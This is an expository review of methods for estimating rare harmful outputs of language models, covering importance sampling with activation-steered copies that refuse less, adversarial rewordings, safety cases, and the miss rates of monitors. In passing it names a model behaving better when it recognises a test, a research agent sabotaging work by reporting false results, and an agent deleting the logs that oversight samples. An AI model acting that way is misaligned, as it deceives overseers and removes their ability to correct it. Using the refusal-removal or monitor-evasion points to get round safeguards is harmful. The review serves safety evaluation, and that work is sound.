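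They used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that predicts hundred-year floods from a few decades of records. If S(τ) is the share of queries with a harm probability above τ, then among n independent queries

P(at least one has a harm probability above τ) = 1 − (1 − S(τ))ⁿ

The forecast needs S(τ) for values of τ higher than any in the test, so the forecaster fits a curve to the highest observed values and extends it.

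Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, 100 have a harm probability above 10⁻⁷, ten are above 10⁻⁶ and one is above 10⁻⁵. The share of queries above a threshold τ falls tenfold whenever τ rises tenfold, so S(τ) = 10⁻⁸/τ. If the pattern continues, one query in a million has a harm probability above 1%, which is a thousand times the highest threshold exceeded in the test. Among a million queries, there is a 63% chance of at least one such query.

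If the pattern held up to a probability of 1, a billion queries would produce about 194 harmful answers. About 125 of them would come from the 0.1% of queries whose harm probability is above 10⁻⁵, and the test contained only one such query. The forecast is also sensitive to the slope. If the share fell twentyfold instead of tenfold at each step above 10⁻⁵, the chance that a million queries include one with a harm probability above 1% would be 12% instead of 63%, and a handful of test queries is too few to reliably distinguish those two slopes.

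According to *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), Jones, Tong and colleagues extrapolated from small sets of prompts to much larger ones with Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models. Their main difficulty was measuring Q(c) for each test query, because it takes many samples. Angell and colleagues explain that Jones, Tong and colleagues instead used the probability that the model would write one fixed, handcrafted harmful text. This takes little compute, but a model can give the same dangerous advice in many wordings, and the probability of one of them may be a poor guide to the total.

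Angell and colleagues tested the forecasting step with their own estimates of Q(c). They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 rewordings of each of 309 StrongREJECT requests, which gave 7,725 queries. They used a random 30% to predict the worst harm probabilities in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they were forecasting from about 2,300 queries to about 5,400, and rewordings of the same request probably appeared in both groups. A developer who tests thousands of queries and expects billions has to extrapolate much further, to requests that nobody has tested in any wording.

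### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe copy

Angell and colleagues estimate Q(c) with importance sampling, an old method for rare events. They sample answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves often, then weight each answer to correct for the alteration:

estimate of Q(c) = (1/k) Σᵢ [P_model(answerᵢ) / P_copy(answerᵢ)] × harmfulᵢ

Here k is the number of sampled answers, and harmfulᵢ is 1 if the grader judges answer i harmful and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the weight, which compares the answer's probability under the real model with its probability under the copy. Both come directly from the models' token probabilities.

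Suppose the real model has a 10⁻⁴ chance of giving a harmful answer and the copy has a 50% chance. A sample of 500 answers from the real model will contain no harmful ones about 95% of the time. A sample of 500 from the copy will contain about 250. If each of those is 5,000 times less likely under the real model, it is given a weight of 0.0002, and the estimate of the real model's rate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 10⁻⁴.

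Angell and colleagues make the copy by activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. They compare the average activations on harmful and harmless instructions and partly remove the difference, which makes the model less likely to refuse. Stronger steering produces harmful answers more often, but the answers become less like the real model's and the weights more uneven. They therefore blend the copy's token probabilities with the real model's, and switch back to the real model after the first few tokens. They set the steering strength, the blend and the switching point with an automatic search on 10% of the requests.

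They compared estimates from 1,000 samples of the copy with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples of the real model. Most agreed well, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy. They report that 500 samples are enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, each tested on 20 leading but harmless questions. Its advantage over ordinary sampling was larger where the behaviour was rarer.

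The 10,000 ordinary samples are a weak reference for the rarest cases, though. At a true probability of 10⁻³, they give a rate between about 0.05% and 0.18%. At 10⁻⁴, they contain no harmful answer 37% of the time, and the comparison left out every request where this happened. At 10⁻⁵, the comparison would leave out about nine in ten requests, and the reference value for the rest would be at least ten times too high. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the method's estimates around 10⁻³, weaker evidence around 10⁻⁴, and almost none for the far smaller estimates it also produces, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4.

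Importance sampling is unbiased, so its estimates are right on average, but any single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the real model can cause two kinds of harm, each with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The copy produces the first kind in half its answers and the second in only one of every 100,000. In 500 samples, the second kind almost never appears, so the estimate is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the true total. In about one run in 200, it appears with a weight of 5, and the estimate is about 1%, a hundred times too high. A developer who runs the method once will probably get the low figure, with no sign that it is wrong.

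Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) designed the method in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* around this problem. They change the weights of a copy of the model, rather than its activations, and train the copy with a signal that rises as the text gets closer to the rare event. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and the training strengthens this penalty when a few samples begin to dominate the total. The method needs no examples of the harmful behaviour. They note that Angell and colleagues need such examples to build and tune their copy, and that these may be hard to get if the behaviour is very rare.

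The method was tested on more than 300 events with independently established probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, using GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion parameters. For events below 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2, 128 samples after training gave an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. If the true probability is 10⁻⁸, the estimate would typically fall between 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, which over a billion queries means between 0.6 and 160 expected harmful answers. For events between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ that depend on particular tokens appearing, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the cost of training. But these are small models, and a token is far easier to detect than a harmful answer.

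Both methods need access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor can use them only with the developer's help or on an open model. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions, and only models that do not write out their reasoning before answering.

### Splitting a rare event into common steps

Another approach divides the rare event into a series of more common ones. Give every possible case a score s that rises as the case gets closer to the event, and choose levels L₁ < L₂ < … that end at the event itself. Then

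P(event) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₃ | s ≥ L₂) × …

If one case in ten passes each level, nine levels give a probability of 10⁻⁹. The algorithm starts with 1,000 cases, keeps the 100 with the highest scores, and copies them until it has 1,000 again. It moves each copy by small random steps, rejects any step that would take its score below the level, and repeats this at the next level. If the 1,000 cases at every level were independent, the final estimate would have a standard error of about 28%, and ordinary sampling would need more than ten billion cases to match it.

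Parulekar and Liu (2026) apply splitting to Wu and Hilton's problem in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Small random steps are difficult in text because changing one word can have a large effect, so they move through the model's final-layer activations instead. Each activation is a list of numbers that determines the next token, and the score measures how close the rare token is to being the model's top choice.

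They compare their method with several from Wu and Hilton. Some of these search for inputs that trigger the rare token and reweight them, as in importance sampling. For the rarest tokens, the search often finds no such input, so the estimate is exactly zero. Others work with activations, and the strongest of these is quadratic logit decomposition. It splits each observed activation into a part that favours the rare token and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder, so 10,000 observations give 100 million artificial ones. This assumes that the part and the remainder are independent, which they often aren't, and the method tends to overestimate rare probabilities.

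Splitting avoids that assumption but makes another. When it moves an activation, it relies on a fitted approximation of the activations real text produces. If the approximation allows activations no real input would cause, the estimate counts failures that can't happen, and if it leaves out real activations, the estimate is too low. Parulekar and Liu tested both methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, for tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting was better on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better, because it mostly overestimated.

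Researchers have also borrowed methods from physics. Dorman and colleagues repeatedly cut a story off, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result so that the stories drift towards the rare property. They used this to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. Yang and colleagues tried the method on their own events and report that it never produced any with a verified probability below about 10⁻⁵.

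### Scoring an estimate of zero

The result of such a comparison depends on how researchers measure error. Ordinary squared error is nearly useless here. If the true probability is 10⁻⁶, an estimate of zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹², which looks excellent. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the truth to the estimate:

loss = truth/estimate − ln(truth/estimate) − 1

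The loss is zero when the estimate equals the true probability and infinite when the estimate is zero. To avoid infinite losses, Wu and Hilton first rescaled each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real application.

Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

loss = q^(α−2) × ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

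The small number ε prevents division by zero. The exponent α sets the relative penalty for underestimates and overestimates. The loss penalizes underestimates more when α is above 1.5 and overestimates more when it is below 1.5. The factor in front makes the penalty for a tenfold error about the same for rare events as for common ones. The loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, so forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting a probability other than their best estimate.

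The table applies the formula with ε set to a thousandth of the true probability.

| α | Tenfold overestimate | Tenfold underestimate | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error, rescaled) | 40.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 59 |
| 2 (close to Itakura–Saito) | 1.4 | 6.6 | 993 |

With squared error, a method that always returned zero would beat one ten times too high. With α = 2, a safety auditor who fears missing a danger would prefer the overestimate, and even a method ten times too low would do far better than one that returned zero. The choice of α is a judgement about how bad each kind of error is, so two auditors could reasonably rank the same methods differently. Computing the loss also requires the true probabilities, so auditors can compare methods only on events whose probabilities have already been measured in another way.

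### Proven lower limits

All of these methods give estimates, which can be wrong in either direction. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, instead compute a lower limit that is certain to be no higher than the true probability. All the answers a model could give to a prompt form a tree, with a branch for each possible next token. The probability of any beginning of an answer is the product of the token probabilities along its path. If an answer counts as harmful as soon as its beginning is harmful, then

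probability of a harmful answer ≥ sum of the probabilities of the separate harmful beginnings found so far

The search uses a steering direction, much like the one Angell and colleagues use, to decide which branches to explore first. A bad direction slows the search but can't make the limit false, because the algorithm adds up only probabilities it has computed exactly.

Nazeri and colleagues allowed each method 1,000 generated tokens and counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. The table compares their limits with the 95% confidence upper limits from ordinary sampling when it finds no harmful answers. The model chose each token from its ten most probable ones, and temperature controls how random that choice is.

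| Model | Temperature | Proven lower limit | Upper limit from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.4 | 3.6 × 10⁻³⁴ | 26.4% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.4 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.0 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2% |

The upper limits are so high because 1,000 tokens were enough for only about 12 answers from Phi-4 and 70 to 90 from Llama. The true probability could lie anywhere between the two limits, a range of at least five orders of magnitude. A lower limit above zero proves that the model can produce the harmful answer, but a lower limit can never prove that the harm is rare. The search also returns examples that a developer can use in training.

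In principle, the same tree also gives a guaranteed upper limit, since the probability of harm is at most 1 minus the total probability of the complete harmless answers found. But certifying a rate below one in a million would require finding harmless answers that together make up more than 99.9999% of the probability, which looks impractical for long answers.

### What a clean test sheet proves

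Most developers report something simpler, such as that a model gave no harmful answers to a benchmark of a few hundred prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the research laboratory of the security company APIsec, calculates how much such a result should change someone's mind. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures. Kaur compares two hypotheses about the harm rate, an elevated rate p and an acceptable rate that is a fraction r of it. After n independent prompts without a harmful answer, the likelihood ratio is

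Λ = P(no harm | elevated rate) / P(no harm | acceptable rate) = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds of an elevated rate by Λ gives the new odds. A ratio of 0.1 makes the elevated rate ten times less likely relative to the acceptable one, and a ratio near 1 means that the test taught the evaluator almost nothing. To reach a ratio of τ, the evaluator needs about

n ≈ −ln τ / [p × (1 − r)]

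prompts. The table gives Kaur's figures for r = 0.5, where the acceptable rate is half the elevated one, next to the number of harmful answers that the elevated rate would cause.

| Elevated rate | Harmful answers per billion queries | Clean prompts to shift the odds 2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
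| 0.01% | 100,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

AdvBench, a popular benchmark of 520 harmful requests, is therefore large enough for a tenfold shift at a harm rate of 1%. Kaur argues from this that critics who call such benchmarks worthless are overcorrecting. A model with a 1% rate should produce about five harmful answers in 520, so seeing only one favours the lower rate, and seeing none favours it even more strongly.

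The tenfold shift favours a rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1%, but a model with a rate of 0.5% would still give 5 million harmful answers in a billion queries. That model would pass all 458 prompts only one time in ten, so passing all of them suggests that the true rate is below both 0.5% and 1%, without showing how far below.

For rare harms, the number of test prompts needed becomes impractically large. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the largest feasible test. With r = 0.5, finding no harmful answers in a test of that size shifts the odds by less than a factor of two if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, or 14,000 harmful answers per billion queries. The choice of r matters little, since comparing the elevated rate with a rate of zero only lowers the boundary to about 0.7 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below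 the boundary, because nobody has measured those rates well. If one does, Kaur argues, developers should stop enlarging the benchmark and look for other kinds of evidence.

The shift needed depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the evaluator starts with even odds, the odds have to shift a hundredfold. At a rate of 0.01%, that takes 92,097 clean prompts, while the largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100.

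The boundary applies only to counts of independent trials, so it does not limit importance sampling. With this method, Angell and colleagues can estimate probabilities for a chosen request that are too small for any feasible benchmark to detect. The estimates account for randomness in the model's answers, but not for harmful requests missing from the test.

### Assumptions behind a clean sheet

Kaur's figures are based on counting every prompt as a separate trial, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. A standard correction, which Kaur treats as a first approximation, divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information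 as 153 independent ones. This raises the upper limit on the harm rate after a test with no harmful outputs from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

Developers also need to specify what they are counting. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and counted the prompts with a harmful response. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate the rate per response from the published numbers.

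The grading rule must also stay fixed, since a stricter grader finds more harm and so changes the rate being tested. The test prompts must resemble the ones users will send. Kaur measured how similar in meaning the prompts in two benchmarks were to 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. Prompts within a benchmark had an average similarity of 0.19 to each other but only 0.055 to the real queries. Real attackers may write prompts closer to the benchmarks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such attacks that could be used to check this.

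A model might also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual, in which case a test with no harmful outputs would be weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies.

Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence than fixed prompts. If a red team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, a single failed campaign shifts the odds ninefold toward the model being acceptable, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the team would also break acceptable models 85% of the time, five failed campaigns together shift the odds only 7.6-fold. Kaur made these rates up for illustration. To measure them, a developer has to run the same team against a model known to be unsafe and one known to be acceptable, and Kaur reports that almost no laboratory publishes even the success rate against an unsafe model. A whole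 campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it uses, because each prompt builds on the answers to the previous ones.

### Agents that keep their progress

An AI agent may need to complete several steps to do something dangerous, such as setting up its own servers. Full successes are rare in tests, so evaluators divide the task into milestones and run the agent a few times from just before each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked what zero successes in such a test show about an agent that can try many times.

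Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. At 97.5% confidence, that record is still compatible with a success rate of 8.8% per attempt at every milestone. If any failure sends the agent back to the start, it has to pass all four in a row. For B attempts and k milestones, the probability that it ever finishes is at most

(B − k + 1) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

With an 8.8% chance at each of four milestones, the agent's chance of passing all four in a row stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, or 185 by a more exact computer-assisted calculation. But if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, and the same record supports the 1% claim for no more than ten attempts.

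The difference grows with the number of attempts. An agent with a 5% success rate at each milestone would fail all 40 test attempts about 13% of the time, so a test with no successes would not be surprising. If the agent loses its progress after every failure, its chance of finishing within 100 attempts is at most 0.06%. If it keeps its progress, the chance is 74%. An evaluator therefore needs to know what the agent saves between attempts, such as files, passwords or notes, before basing any claim about deployment on a test with no successes.

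Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also assume that the agent's chance of success at a milestone is never higher in deployment than in the test, whatever has happened before, and they stress that the test does not check this. Capping only the average success rate would not be enough. Suppose 10% of runs start with some advantage, such as a leaked password, that guarantees success at both milestones of a two-step task, and all other runs fail. Each milestone has a 10% success rate when tested separately, so independence would imply a 1% chance of passing both, but the real chance is 10%. Errors on ten camera images of the same pedestrian are correlated for a similar reason.

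### Queries that an adversary chooses

All these estimates depend on where the queries come from. Some are for a single fixed prompt, and others are averages over a set of prompts or a chosen random distribution. A developer can apply them to deployment only if users send similar queries.

In the experiment with 25 rewordings by Grok-3, Angell and colleagues found that a harmless-looking change to a prompt's wording could change its estimated harm probability by several orders of magnitude. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated harm probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ on one request about spreading xenophobia and 28% on the worst rewording of it. The rewordings were not designed as attacks, so an ordinary user could have written any of them by chance.

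*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to generate artificial prompts from random numbers, then uses splitting to estimate how often a prompt makes the target model write extremely long or repetitive answers. The method needs only the target's answers, so it also works on commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. The results varied considerably with the model that generated the prompts, so the paper presents its probabilities as a common measure for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

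Testing on prompts that resemble real traffic would make the estimate more representative of deployment. Eshra and colleagues note that OpenAI has done this with a method called deployment simulation, which can't measure very rare events. Even a perfect sample of last month's queries would not cover new ones written by an attacker.

An attacker can also repeat a query. With a harm probability of 10⁻⁴, a single attempt nearly always fails, but 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. If rewording the request raises the probability to 28%, ten attempts have a 96% chance. An attacker looks for the wording with the highest harm probability they can find, while the developer's estimate is an average.

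A small number of attackers can account for most harmful outputs. Suppose ordinary queries cause harm once in a million, and one query in 10,000 comes from an attacker whose wording produces a harmful answer 10% of the time. In a billion queries, ordinary users get about 1,000 harmful answers and the attackers get 10,000. A developer who relied on a perfect estimate of the ordinary rate would underestimate the total by a factor of 11, and the factor would grow if the wording spread online.

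## Confidence claims in safety cases for frontier AI

Testing alone can't show that a language model's worst outputs are rare enough, so developers have started to combine test results with other evidence in safety cases like those for driverless cars. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable general-purpose models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The explanation usually ends with an unqualified claim, such as that deploying the model poses no unacceptable risk. An executive or regulator who acts on that claim also needs to know how likely it is to be true.

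### Claims, arguments and evidence

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and car makers, healthcare providers and others later adopted them, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A safety case has a main claim at the top, which an argument divides into narrower and narrower claims until each of the lowest ones (the leaves) can rest directly on evidence.

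Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote a safety case template for the risk that criminals use a model for hacking. Its main claim is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. This is supported by the claims that in any realistic setting, even with its safeguards removed, the system would not help attackers who use conventional methods, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. To support the first of these, the developer describes likely attackers, chooses test tasks that stand in for the steps of an attack, and reports how badly the model does on them.

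This is an inability argument because it rests on the model being unable to cause the harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) also describes arguments that a capable model is under strong enough control, can be trusted not to cause harm, or has been judged safe by credible AI advisers.

AI confidence can enter a safety case as the output of a component. For example, a grader model that counts harmful answers gives each answer a score, and the reported harm rate depends on the cut-off. A monitor can also alert a person to an agent's action when its confidence score crosses a threshold. Developers can measure the errors of a grader or a monitor on thousands of labelled examples. The assessors who write or review the safety case also have a degree of belief that its main claim is true. That belief concerns one claim about one system, so there is no obvious population over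 which to check its calibration.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) illustrate the assessors' belief with the example of a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in twenty, we can have 95% confidence in this one. The 95% describes how reliable the forecaster's method is and is separate from any probability in the forecast.

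A developer can make a weaker claim in order to have more confidence in it. A claim that the model poses no cyber risk is hard to argue for convincingly. A claim that the chance of damage above some amount is at most 1% is weaker, but the argument for it may deserve more confidence. Barrett and colleagues use an assessment method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, and cite their advice that a developer who wants a probability for the system's safety should put it in the claim and argue for it explicitly.

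A small probability inside the claim is worth little if confidence in the argument is modest. Suppose a developer claims that the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack with the model's help is at most 1 in 10,000, and assessors are 95% confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, it puts no limit on the risk, so the assessors can conclude only that the chance is at most

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 5%

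Even if they believe the chance is only 1 in 100 when the argument is wrong, the total is about 6 in 10,000, six times the claimed limit. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg made the same point in 2010 about scientific estimates of very small risks, where the chance that the reasoning is flawed can be far larger than the estimated risk.

Barrett and colleagues calculated confidence in a fragment of the cyber template whose seven components all have to hold. One method multiplies the confidence levels of the components. The other adds up the doubts, so seven components at 99% confidence give a total doubt of 7%. By either method, 95% confidence in the fragment's claim required about 99.3% confidence in every component. The table extends the calculation to an argument with 50 components.

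| Confidence in each component | 7 components, multiplied | 7 components, doubts added | 50 components, multiplied | 50 components, doubts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 65% | 8% | 0% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% | 61% | 50% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 95% | 95% |

Multiplying the confidence in each component to get confidence in the overall claim assumes that the components fail independently. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives a lower limit that holds however the failures are related. For seven components at 95%, that limit is 65%. If the same mistake would make all seven fail together, confidence in the claim would equal confidence in the weakest one, so it could be anywhere from 65% to 95%.

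Barrett and colleagues caution that their result depends on every component being necessary. A developer could instead give two arguments for the same claim. If each has a 90% chance of being sound and they fail independently, the chance that at least one is sound is 99%. If both rely on the same test results, that chance may be little more than 90%. Barrett and colleagues consider it an open question whether any practical method can reach the confidence that catastrophic harms would require.

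### Probabilities from a panel of language models

To get probabilities for the leaves, engineers often use the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, read each other's anonymized reasons and then revise. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with language models and had them estimate the probability of defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a claim. One possible defeater for the hacking template is that the testers wrote poor prompts and so missed what the model can do.

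Their reason was that outsiders have little cause to trust a developer's private judgement, while anyone can rerun a panel of models and read its reasoning. But a panel can return the same wrong number every time. Models trained on similar text may share biases, and agreement among them is then weak evidence. In an earlier study, for example, three models all overestimated the chance of real events.

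A better check would compare past estimates with what happened, as one can for a weather forecaster. To show at 95% confidence that claims rated 99.3% are true at least that often, an evaluator would need about 430 such claims, all of them true. Nobody has a record like that for frontier AI. Outcomes also take time to observe, and a year without a successful attack doesn't prove that a claim was true, although a successful attack can prove it false. This check is hardest for leaves about the future, such as whether attackers will find a use for the model that the testers didn't consider.

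Barrett and colleagues found it hard to justify the numbers but thought that producing them improved the safety case. The numbers can show where more work would help. If six of the seven components have 99.3% confidence and one has 90%, confidence in the claim is about 86%. Raising the weak component to 99.3% adds nine points, while removing all doubt about one of the others adds less than one point. They also recommend ranking defeaters by how badly each would damage the argument's logic, how likely it is to be true and how much work it would take to resolve. People from outside the company should look for defeaters too, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

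Standards in other industries, such as ISO 26262 for car electronics and DO-178C for aircraft software, specify how much rigour each level of risk requires. Frontier AI has no equivalent, so each developer decides for itself when its assurance work is sufficient.

### How confidence moves through an argument

A single percentage can't show whether evidence is lacking or conflicting. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each part of an argument an opinion in subjective logic, which splits confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r results for a claim and s against it, belief is r / (r + s + 2) and disbelief is s / (r + s + 2). The rest is uncertainty, and the expected probability is belief plus half the uncertainty, as in the estimates of the pedestrian detector's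 recall.

Suppose a developer runs 18 test attacks and its safeguards stop all of them. Belief is 0.90, uncertainty is 0.10 and the expected probability of stopping an attack is 95%. Another developer runs 1,978 tests with 98 failures. The expected probability is also 95%, but uncertainty is only 0.001 and disbelief is 0.05. The first developer can learn a lot from more testing, while the second needs better safeguards.

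Herd and colleagues then replace each link in the argument with a rule for combining opinions. If two teams each stop 18 of 18 attacks and their evidence is independent, the results add up to 36 successes, and the expected probability rises from 95% to 97%. If both teams used the same attacks, the rule for dependent evidence averages their opinions, and the probability stays at 95%. People still have to decide which rule applies, and a developer who treats overlapping evidence as independent will overstate confidence.

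The link between evidence and claim receives its own opinion, called a warrant. Suppose assessors are 95% sure that a model truly fails the hacking tasks. They think there is a 90% chance that a model which fails them gives attackers no real help, and a 20% chance if it passes. Then

P(no real help) = 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 86.5%

More testing can raise the 95% to 100%, but the result cannot exceed 90% without better evidence that the tasks resemble real attacks. The 90% is itself a judgement, and the calculus cannot correct it if it is wrong, but it does make the judgement visible to reviewers, who can object.

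### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without most of the engineering practice behind it. One of their examples is the hacking template, which links evidence directly to the claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of attack, without the argument that should explain why the evidence supports the claim. Assessors therefore have no inference to examine or warrant to assign a probability to. This objection seems right, and it concerns the template's hardest claim to support, since tests built from known attacks reveal little about unknown ones.

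Feakins and colleagues' broader complaint is that frontier AI safety cases start too late. In aviation or nuclear power, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. Frontier AI safety cases mostly begin when the model is finished and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, with testing as one step among many. They warn that a safety case written only to justify a release can become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already taken. They see a similar worry in Ryan Greenblatt's criticism that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

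The missing history matters for confidence because it could contain independent evidence. A record that a developer removed material about hacking from the training data would support an inability claim even if the tests were flawed. Better records would probably add less confidence for language models than they do for aircraft, though. Engineers can calculate much of an engine blade's strength from its shape and material, but nobody can yet predict a language model's behaviour from its training choices in that way.

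### Errors that people can correct

Some claims need much less confidence than others, depending on the stakes of individual decisions. In a 2021 post on low-stakes alignment, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions, so that only average behaviour over a long period matters. The period has to be much longer than the time needed to collect new data and retrain. Developers can then judge a random sample of decisions and keep training on the results, which corrects bad behaviour before the errors add up to serious harm. A situation is high-stakes if one error could cause unacceptable harm.

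Buhl, Pfau and co-authors at AISI built a safety case on this idea in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate, in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers to a judge. The argument has four main claims:

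- The agent has become good at debate.
- An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- The agent will not become much less honest during deployment, because training continues.
- The deployment can tolerate some errors.

The last claim is necessary because of the word "mostly." Suppose the agent makes 10,000 decisions between corrections, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. The agent then makes ten errors per period on average. The table shows the probability of harm in one period, depending on how many errors it takes to cause harm.

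| Errors needed to cause unacceptable harm | Chance of harm in one period |
|---|---|
| 50 | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 20 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 99.995% |

The error rate and the correction are the same in every row. If one error is enough to cause harm, retraining at the end of the period comes too late. To keep the chance of harm below 1% per period, the developer would have to reduce the error rate to one in a million, and showing this by testing would take about 3 million decisions without an error.

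Even the top row holds only if errors are spread out, but an agent's errors may cluster, as a detector's misses do. If the agent got every decision wrong in one period out of 1,000 and none wrong in the rest, the average would be the same, but the chance of 50 or more errors in a period would be 0.1%. An agent that misbehaved only when it saw a particular opportunity could produce this pattern.

Correction also requires someone to notice the errors. A false result in a routine experiment will probably come to light when someone builds on it. A similar one in a test that decides whether to release a new model could be the one error that matters, so the stakes depend on how people use an output as well as on the output itself. Some actions, such as deleting the logs from which the developer samples decisions, could also end the correction process, which makes them high-stakes errors even if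 they look minor.

A low average error rate therefore supports a claim of safety for decisions that people can check and reverse in time. A research agent also takes other actions, such as changing access rights or running code on shared servers. A safety case has to list these actions and support each with something stronger than an average. The assessors' confidence should also reflect the chance that the list is incomplete.

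### The miss rate of a monitor

Developers commonly use monitors to stop high-stakes errors. A monitor is a program that scores each action an agent takes and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose agents take a million actions and ten are harmful. A monitor that gives every action a score of 0.00001 is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, and its Brier score of about 0.00001 looks excellent. But it can't catch any of the ten harmful actions without flagging all million, because every action has the same score.

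Calibration constrains P(harmful | score), the share of harmful actions among those with a given score. A safety claim about a monitor needs a limit on the miss rate, which reverses the condition:

miss rate = P(score below threshold | harmful)

To measure a monitor's recall, or its miss rate (1 minus recall), developers need examples of harmful actions, and ordinary traffic contains almost none. They can collect recorded incidents or have people and models stage harmful behaviour. If the monitor catches all of 300 independent examples, the zero-failure bound puts its miss rate at no more than about 1%. At that rate, if 10,000 of a billion actions were harmful, the monitor could miss 100 of them. If a single miss is unacceptable and the developer wants fewer than 0.1 expected misses, the miss rate has to be below 1 in 100,000. Showing that takes about 300,000 independent harmful examples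 without a miss.

Conformal prediction can set the score at which a monitor flags an action. If the monitor flags every action that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring of 999 harmful examples, it will miss at most 0.1% of new harmful actions on average. Like other conformal guarantees, this is an average over cases that resemble the examples, so the monitor could still miss every instance of one rare kind of harmful action.

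High recall usually means many false alarms. Suppose about 10 in every million actions are harmful. A monitor that catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would raise about 10,000 alarms per million actions, and only about one in 1,000 would be real. Paying people to read them all would be expensive, and the readers might stop reading carefully.

### OpenAI's layered monitoring

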